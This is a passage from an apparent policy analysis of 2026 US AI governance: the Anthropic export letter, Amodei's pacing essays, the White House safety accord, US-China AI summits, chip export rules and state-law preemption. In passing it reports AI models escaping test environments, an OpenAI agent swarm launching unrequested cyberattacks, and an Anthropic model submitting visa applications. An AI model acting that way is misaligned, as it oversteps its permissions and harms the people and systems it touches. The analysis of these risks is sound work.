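Lutnick sent his letter three days after the models' release, using a 2018 law that let him act without any other agency's consent. Anthropic complied within hours. An accelerationist government therefore took a leading American product off the market quickly and without a new law.

However, the letter did not stop Anthropic from training a successor. Export law is badly suited to stopping training because it applies to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans throughout. The law could affect development through a company's staff. Rozenshtein notes that a control on model weights would shut out the foreign researchers on whom frontier developers depend. That might slow a company down a good deal, but its American researchers could carry on, so a halt would need other legal powers.

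The letter also applied to only one company. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Even then, developers could keep building more capable models for their own use, including for AI research.

On the closed-window reading, a shock should bring tighter security but no limits on development. This one fits that reading, since it brought a better classifier, more government testing and a secret framework for reviewing releases, but no such limits. But the shock was small, a contested jailbreak with no reported victims, so it is weak evidence about how the federal government would respond to a disaster. The quick settlement is more discouraging for anyone who wants a halt. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government also wanted to end the dispute quickly, because a long ban could shake confidence in the whole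 American AI industry. A halt would put a government under the same pressure for years.

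## September 2026: the president refuses an industry call to slow down

In June the government restricted an AI company against its will. In September the heads of several AI companies called for slower development, which would need the government's help, and Trump rejected the idea within two days. Later that month he and six companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls. The episode is the most direct test so far of how he responds to a request for restraint, though none of these executives asked for a halt.

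### The employees' statement

Employees of the leading AI companies had moved first, publishing "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement addressed to the US government, on 28 July. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the research. The programmer Simon Willison names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the signers. Nearly 1,400 employees had signed by mid-September, according to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

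Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers increasingly believed that progress might soon call for a slowdown, but that no company could slow down alone without falling behind its competitors.

The request was mild. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers wanted tools for slowing AI down if that became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause. Their proposal resembles the "off switch" in MIRI's research agenda, and the government could have accepted it without delaying any training runs.

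### What Amodei asked for

Amodei went further on 12 September, arguing in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models now. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the summer's security incidents, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments. In the worst incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

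He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. The evaluators check how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and they report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
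3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify that those governments comply.

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to working with the evaluators and asked governments to require other frontier companies to do the same. Anthropic had begun this work by November, according to his follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). No single company could take the other two steps.

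None of this is a halt. Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would ban training runs well below the scale of today's frontier models, possibly for decades.

Much of the difference comes from how hard each side thinks alignment is. Amodei believes today's models are capable enough to learn from. He thought the pause campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in far more capable systems. If they are right, a year or two spent studying weaker systems may not be enough.

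Amodei explicitly ruled out a halt in his November follow-up essay. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. He is therefore not an ally of alignment pessimists on the central question of whether to halt, but his plan would create some of what a halt needs, including inspectors inside the companies and talks with China about limits.

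### Support from his rivals

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, also agreed. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who agreed. Just before the essay appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist had said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed.

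These men run most of the leading American developers, but they had agreed on a general direction without a plan. Anton Leicht, one of the two Carnegie researchers, pointed out on 15 September that the industry still had to decide what "paced" development meant. It could mean a threshold for what models can do, a limit on computing power, or a rule on how a company splits its resources between new and existing models. Apart from Amodei's ideas, Leicht had heard little of substance from the companies. The companies also had not agreed on how to check compliance, and his colleague Scott Singer described the science of verification as "nascent".

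So Trump had no finished proposal to consider. He could have said so or asked for one, but he objected to the idea of slowing down.

### The refusal and its reasons

On Thursday 10 September, two days before Amodei's essay appeared, Trump dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction as he left Dallas. On Sunday 13 September, reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him about the slowdown. He replied that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it there, and that "whoever wins with AI wins", as Stanciuc reports. He said "we can put guardrails", but complained of "negative forces" raising "things that won't happen".

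The next day Trump called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. In the live five-minute call, Trump told him "It's a hoax" and promised that robots would not take over the world. He wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to Garekar. That month he also promised not to allow a slowdown.

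The president also distrusted the executives' motives, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". David Sacks, his former AI adviser, said the call looked like "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies wanted rules that would hold back newer rivals. The two objections cannot both be right, because rules that bankrupt the leading companies would not protect them from competition.

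Sacks's version is more plausible. Amodei himself expected coordinated pacing to give developers more time and let them keep their commercial advantage, and a large company can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. Sacks also suggested that the companies feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. But companies can have selfish reasons to warn about a real danger, so Sacks's charge is not evidence about whether this danger is real. He accepted that an unreleased model might be frightening enough to justify slowing down. He wrote that a company in that position should act responsibly and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

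Huang has dismissed AI's risks as overblown. He also has a financial interest, since his company would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown. His dissent still mattered because Trump could reject the developers' request with one of the industry's most powerful executives on his side. Beijing also rejected the idea, calling it "fearmongering".

In September 2026 the president refused a demand much smaller than a halt, even though the heads of the leading AI developers and well over a thousand employees favoured it. If opposition from AI companies were the main obstacle to limits on development, Washington should at least have offered to discuss such limits. Of the two readings, the refusal supports the closed-window one, on which something larger than one industry's lobbying is preventing limits.

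Trump's reasons for refusing may not all apply to his successor, who will face the rivalry with China but may not believe that the danger is a hoax. Without that belief, the mutual restraint in Carlsmith's example becomes possible again. Vance's speech in Paris had left open whether the administration disbelieved in the danger or gave it a low priority, but after September there is little doubt that the president disbelieves in it. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he will not seek a halt before January 2029, but weaker evidence about whoever takes office then.

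### The antitrust problem

Sacks's advice to slow down without asking permission works for a single company but not for companies acting together, because American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could see a joint promise to delay better models as similar to a cartel's agreement to limit production, whatever the motive.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the race between developers as a collective-action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it is in its interest to defect. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors, but agreeing with them to slow down risks an antitrust lawsuit. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. According to Stanciuc,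 Amodei asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety.

Trump could therefore obstruct an agreement on pace by doing nothing. Leicht mentions that the president could also use antitrust law to stop the companies from coordinating, but presents this as something that "some argue", not as a threat Trump had made. Even an unspoken threat might deter a company's lawyers, especially after the government used export law in June in a way few people expected.

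Antitrust law is an obstacle to a voluntary slowdown, and because the president refused to help remove that obstacle, each company could only act on its own. A halt imposed by law would largely avoid this problem. If Congress banned training runs above a certain size, each company would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with its rivals.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, five weeks before the midterm elections, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson met technology executives at the White House. The meeting was meant to address Americans' fears about AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump signed a two-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Nadella, who had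 supported a slowdown, was not among the signatories.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four steps most fully. Each company should set up internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks as well as models that break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they uncover.

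Compared with what Amodei had asked for two and a half weeks earlier, the accord is modest:

| | Amodei's essay, 12 September | Accord, 29 September |
|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access | An independent external auditor or evaluator |
| Legal force | Governments require the evaluators | Voluntary |
| Work between companies | Common safety standards, with government help on legal obstacles | Regular meetings on standards and best practices |
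| Pace of development | Agreed limits | No limit |

The text says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." "These steps" are the four steps, so even a law that grew out of this passage need not limit how capable a model may be. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

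Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that the companies were "really going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Zuckerberg said that the executives had drafted the principles themselves. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the measures or had promised to. It also quoted Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on technology and society, as saying that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Amodei, who had just signed, told reporters that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

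The accord does show that Trump responds to pressure. Fifteen days after calling the fears a hoax, he signed a document under which companies are to monitor their models' alignment during training. The 2025 AI Action Plan did not list loss of human control among the risks that federal testers should look for. On the temporary reading, such movement under the same president is a hopeful sign.

Trump gave up nothing he had said he wanted in making this concession, though. The companies had written the principles and were already following some of them, and Huang, who thinks the risks are overblown, was willing to sign. Trump could believe that AI poses no danger and still see the political value of a signing ceremony. The concession is therefore weak evidence of whether he, or a later president under heavier pressure, would make one that required a substantial sacrifice.

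### What came of the accord

At the White House, Trump had spoken of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name someone to oversee the agreement. On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The force may be the promised committee, but Trump gave it a wider job. *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, describes that job as coordinating federal work on AI so that the United States continues to lead the world.

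The force has no authority from Congress, as Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. Ferguson's presence is still interesting because his commission enforces antitrust law and could decide not to pursue companies that coordinate on safety. Private parties and state governments could still sue those companies.

The force's first action was tougher than the accord. It told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. As with the June letter, officials reacted to one company's incident and did not limit what anyone could develop.

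On 15 October the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle rapid AI development. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). One of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability", which is close to what alignment pessimists worry about. However, Sacks co-chairs the council that will write it.

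Amodei kept asking for regulation, and in his November essay he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the pace of the frontier, and "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". A speed limit on AI-run research would overlap with the MIRI draft's controls on research, but Amodei wants it as part of continued development.

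Mascellino notes that several of the summer's incidents happened during tests, so rules on how companies develop and test their models would matter. Taking a product off the market, as the government did in June, would not have prevented those incidents. The accord applies to training, but it gives no official the power to stop a training run when an auditor finds something alarming.

On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House published dates for the accord's commitments. By 31 December each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 minimum internal standards for those controls are to be in place, and each company "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline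 for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

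## Policy towards China: rivalry, chip sales and summits

Rivalry with China is the part of Trump's case against an AI slowdown that will outlast his presidency. His policy towards China has been less strict than his speeches suggest. He has let NVIDIA sell China some powerful AI chips and has made small agreements about AI with Beijing, though none that would slow development.

### The race argument

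The usual case against stopping has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The country that leads in advanced AI will gain decisive power over its rivals.
2. China will not stop developing AI, whatever the United States does.
3. So if the United States stops, China will take the lead and gain that power.

This is a good argument against a halt by the United States alone, since China would catch up within six to twelve months, by the estimates of Scher and colleagues and of Gan. It is much weaker against a halt that binds both countries. Inspectors would check that China had stopped, and the United States could start again if it had not, so the premise that China will not stop would no longer hold.

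The premise that the leader in AI gains decisive power would still hold, and it would make a mutual halt harder to keep. The more power the lead would bring, the more each government could gain by cheating, and the more proof it would want that the other was complying.

A government that mainly fears a Chinese victory in the AI race should welcome a verified halt, but one that expects to win would have to give up its expected victory, however good the inspections. The AI Action Plan's goal of global dominance suggests that the administration expects to win. So do Trump's remarks to reporters on 26 September, just after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping: "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, Al Jazeera, 2026).

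Alignment pessimists have a different reply. They argue that the first country to build a superintelligence gains decisive power only if it can control the system, and gains nothing if nobody can. A president who accepted this would have a reason to stop even while ahead.

### What Washington has sold to China

Chinese developers are short of advanced chips, so anyone who accepted both premises would be reluctant to sell them any. The administration has changed its position on such sales several times.

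| Date | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | NVIDIA needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China | No end date; sales stopped |
| July and August 2025 | The government agrees to grant H20 licences | NVIDIA agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump says NVIDIA may sell the stronger H200 | Approved customers only; 25% for the government; no Blackwell chips |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department writes the H200 decision into its rules | Case-by-case licences; independent testing; China may get at most half the volume sold in the United States |
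| November 2026 | The Commerce Department moves to close a loophole in the chip controls | An interim final rule, issued three days before Trump met Xi |

NVIDIA had designed the H20 to be weak enough to meet the Biden administration's export limits. The H200 is several times as powerful. It calculates about as fast as the H100, the chip that the MIRI draft agreement uses as its unit, and has more memory. Sixteen H200s would therefore bring a Chinese site roughly to the size at which the draft requires monitoring, and each large sale would give inspectors more chips to find. Blackwell, the generation after the H200, has stayed off limits to China throughout.

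In practice, China has bought few H200 chips. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for them and said China was trying to build its own chips but was probably many years behind (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). NVIDIA has stopped selling the H200 under licence but still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

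The November rule followed a scandal over NVIDIA chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a woman whom investigators suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. Huang briefly lost his post. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned him twice while he was out, and that Vance offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. At that Senate hearing, on 3 December, Huang conceded that smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA chips into China, but he maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

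### The chip bills in Congress

Congress wants to be stricter than the president. In July, members added three measures on chips to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*. Faisal gives the terms as they stood on 4 December:

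- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It is also aimed at Chinese companies that rent such chips remotely in foreign data centres, and it would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad.
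- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

None of the three would ban the H200 outright. The Overwatch Act would turn the administration's existing refusal to sell Blackwell chips into law, so that Trump could not trade it away in talks with Xi.

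NVIDIA and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the measures, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Similar lobbying by NVIDIA, with White House support, had got another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defence package in 2025. This time the scandal weakened NVIDIA. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). That gave congressional leaders the last approval they needed, but both houses still had to pass the final text and Trump had to sign it.

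The bills have supporters in both parties. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, champions the Overwatch Act, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat from Massachusetts, supports all three. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Warren and the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held a news conference during Xi's September visit to press Trump on his dealings with Xi. This is evidence for the closed-window reading, because it means a Democratic president would probably take office with a party at least as worried about Chinese AI as Trump is.

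A senator can support keeping chips from China and still want both countries to halt, and chip tracking could help verify that they had. In the longer run, though, the controls could make a halt harder to verify by pushing China to make its own chips. The MIRI draft relies on the fact that NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML dominate the supply of advanced chips. The more successfully China builds its own, the less an inspector could learn from those companies' records.

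### Does the administration believe the race argument?

Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should come to depend on American technology. This makes sense if the US and China are competing for customers, but little sense if a six-month lead in AI will soon give a country decisive power, because selling chips to China would shorten the American lead in return for a share of the revenue.

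Trump has applied the argument more strictly to restraint at home than to chip sales. In September he said people who wanted to put brakes on AI were trying to "stop our progress, because we're leading China by a lot". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an International Business Times article, reports that he also called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. At the time, his government was willing to license sales of H200 chips to Chinese companies, which would have helped China more directly than a safety rule in California.

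This does not show that he is insincere. He has kept Blackwell chips from China. He also let the November rule go ahead days before a summit, although new chip curbs could strain the trade truce, according to analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). His officials also disagree with each other. After the NVIDIA scandal, Bessent voiced differences with Lutnick over chip restrictions, but he later played them down.

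The most likely explanation is that Trump holds a weaker version of the argument, in which being ahead in AI is good for American business and military strength but a lead or lag of a few months will not decide the century. He should then be more willing to compromise than someone who thinks everything depends on winning, which might comfort alignment pessimists. But he would also see little reason to give up much for a halt, whereas an official who truly feared a Chinese superintelligence would at least have a motive to negotiate a halt.

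### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The first meeting, in Beijing on 14 and 15 May, produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026). But the United States endorsed the idea of a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" with China, and the two governments later reached an agreement on AI as part of that wider effort.

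Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, less than two weeks after Amodei called for pacing. The two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. This fell short of the breakthrough on AI that some American lawmakers and experts had hoped for. The subject is "super intelligence" in the American text and AI in the Chinese text. Xi said the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

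Trump seemed less interested. He told reporters "We didn't spend that much time talking about it" and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that analysts nonetheless valued the summit's working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel could also help with a halt, because if an AI system escaped its developers' control in either country, the other government might hear about it officially instead of from spies or the press.

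The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Officials described only one in any detail. Bessent said the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". By 28 November neither side had explained how this would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

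President Biden had reached a narrower understanding with Xi in November 2024, that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Trump, who disagreed about most AI policy, have therefore both agreed with China on how armies may use AI, but neither agreed to limit how capable AI may become. Bessent said Trump's understanding with Xi had "nothing to do with competition" and that American companies needed to keep their lead because that was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

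The Shenzhen understanding is a promise about how AI is used, which is roughly the kind of first step that Scher and colleagues imagine. The two governments have not announced any commitment to the next step, advance notice of large training runs. Promises about use are easier to make because they require almost nothing of AI developers.

### Why Beijing rejected the slowdown

China's foreign ministry answered Amodei's September essay within two days. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

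Both were reacting to wider tensions between the two countries as well as to the idea of a slowdown. Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China. A few days earlier, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models by training on their answers. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty: if Washington wants cooperation on safety while it restricts China's compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

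Amodei's proposal would have slowed both countries while the chip controls kept China behind, so China's rejection of it is weak evidence of how China would respond to a halt on equal terms. The MIRI draft would put Chinese and American developers under the same cap. China might find that attractive if it fears what the US would do with its lead, but it might also suspect a trick to stop it just as it was catching up.

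China's position could change, as Leicht and Singer discuss. Singer thinks China's rejection probably reflects its current relations with Washington rather than a permanent view, and that it may shift as Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. There are already some hints of a shift. The head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks, and Xi says the technology must stay under human control. But a government can say this and still build more capable models as fast as possible. China also promotes open-source AI, which would be hard to reconcile with a halt.

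### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, and Burnham wants to use the year to win support for a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

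The proposed Compact does not limit how capable AI may become. Its principle of human control could imply a limit if nobody could control systems above a certain level, but governments could also sign the principle and leave each country to decide what it means. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump could block or dilute anything he disliked, and under the AI Action Plan, American diplomats are supposed to resist burdensome rules in international bodies. He might accept a mild version, since he has already agreed to human control of military AI and to a voluntary accord that includes outside audits. The Compact is most useful to supporters of a halt because it would put the control of AI before Trump and Xi in 2027, with a third government pressing them for an answer.

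### What this means for talks on a halt

Trump cites Chinese competition as a reason not to halt AI development, and Beijing cites American chip controls. But Trump also told reporters that a country in the lead should not cooperate, and on that view he would turn down a mutual halt even if Xi proposed one with full inspections. So until Trump's term ends in January 2029, the first obstacle to talks is in Washington, and an offer from Beijing would probably not remove it.

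The diplomatic record is more encouraging about what could happen later. Despite their rivalry, the two governments agreed within two months on a dialogue, an incident channel and a principle for military AI, even as Congress and the Commerce Department moved to tighten chip controls. A president who feared an uncontrolled superintelligence more than a Chinese one could build on all three agreements. It is unknown whether China would then accept limits on its own developers, because no American president has publicly proposed any.

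## The attempt to override state AI laws, in Congress and in court

While bargaining with Beijing over AI, Trump also tried to stop American states from regulating it. His main request to Congress on AI has been preemption, which means overriding state law with federal law. Congress refused twice in 2025. Trump then turned to an executive order and the courts, but the states have kept their laws on frontier models and passed more.

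### What states can contribute to a halt

No state could bring about a halt. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California could not agree on limits with China. If California banned large training runs on its own, developers could move the work to Texas, which would be easier than moving it abroad.

States can impose duties on developers, though, and California is well placed to do so. Most of the leading developers are based there, and it has enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). A state that makes companies describe their safety tests and report accidents collects information that a government would want before deciding on a halt, and it trains officials to understand that information. Permits and lawsuits can also slow individual projects.

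State laws might also build political support for stricter limits, since a legislator who has voted for reporting rules may find it easier to vote for a cap later. This is speculative, and modest rules could equally persuade voters that somebody has dealt with the problem.

State legislatures considered 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, according to National Conference of State Legislatures figures cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). Many state AI laws deal with matters such as deepfakes, chatbots for children and automated hiring, so the total is a poor measure of support for limits on AI development.

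### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. With some exceptions, the moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws on AI models and automated decision systems. The House passed the bill 215 to 214. Members were voting on the whole budget, so the result is weak evidence of their views on AI.

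The Senate was using a procedure that lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority, but only if each provision affects federal spending or revenue. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the moratorium so that states could not regulate AI if they wanted a share of a new $500 million broadband fund. A late compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. The compromise collapsed within days, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

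That margin exaggerates the opposition. The moratorium had clearly lost by the time of the vote, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Some opponents wanted to protect state authority in general, while others cared about particular laws on children or musicians. The moratorium offered no federal rules to replace the state rules it would have suspended, so a senator could oppose it and still accept preemption as part of a better deal.

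Opinion outside Congress also did not split strictly along party lines. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes preemption, points out that 40 attorneys general from both parties objected to the moratorium, while Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, supported it.

The vote showed that control of both houses did not guarantee the administration the AI policy it wanted. Money and rivalry with China, on which the closed-window reading relies, were not enough to keep Republican senators voting with the administration. But the senators were voting on who may regulate AI, not on whether AI development should stop.

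### The defence bill and the order of 11 December

In November 2025 Republicans were looking for another way to pass preemption (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, which can carry measures that would fail alone, but negotiators left it out.

Trump responded on 11 December with Executive Order 14365, on a national policy framework for AI. *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the order's instructions. None of them can cancel a state law without a further decision by someone else.

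| Who must act | Instruction | What it would take to affect a state law |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws | A court must find the law unconstitutional, preempted or otherwise unlawful |
| Commerce Department | Identify state laws that burden innovation | Another agency or a court must act on the list |
| Commerce Department | Make states with "onerous" laws ineligible for certain broadband funds | The state must choose the money over the law |
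| All agencies | Look for discretionary grants that could carry a similar condition | The state must choose the money over the law |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | Courts must accept that Congress gave the FCC this power |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Apply the federal ban on deceptive practices to laws that alter "truthful outputs" | Courts must accept the FTC's interpretation |
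| White House advisers | Recommend a federal law | Congress must pass it |

Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. An executive order can do so only if it rests on a power that the Constitution or Congress has given the president, and Congress had just declined to give him the power to override state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticised news organisations for reporting that he had blocked the states.

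The funding conditions have a similar weakness. Congress sets the terms of federal grants, and the Supreme Court has held that those terms must be clear to states when they accept the money. A state could therefore sue if the Commerce Department added a condition about AI to an existing broadband programme. The threat of losing funds might still work on a poor state with a weak AI bill, because its legislature could drop the bill before a court ruled.

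The order's exemptions for state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own purchases of AI limit what the White House advisers may recommend to Congress, but not which laws the task force may challenge. State laws on frontier models are not among the listed exemptions. The order also tells the Commerce Department to flag disclosure rules that violate the First Amendment, and disclosure is California's main requirement for frontier developers.

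The Commerce Department's list was due by 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The FTC published a proposed policy statement in the summer and took comments until 31 July. It used Colorado's AI law as its example, arguing that such a law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The FTC's theory is that a company deceives its customers if it makes a model's answers less truthful to comply with a state law.

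The Colorado law required companies to guard against discrimination by algorithms. Tech Policy Press objects that it never expressly required them to build in ideological bias. In its comments on the proposal, EPIC (2026) argued that the FTC had not shown why obeying such a law would deceive anyone, and that the agency had no authority to preempt state law anyway. Arnold & Porter (2026) noted that Colorado had already repealed the law. Even if courts accepted the FTC's theory, it would fit rules about a model's output to users much better than rules about reporting accidents to a state office.

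### The court cases in Colorado and Minnesota

Colorado's 2024 AI Act required AI developers and the organisations using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing that the law forced it to put the state's preferred views into its products. On 24 April the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law. The department objected that the law exempted algorithms meant to advance diversity or "redress historic discrimination".

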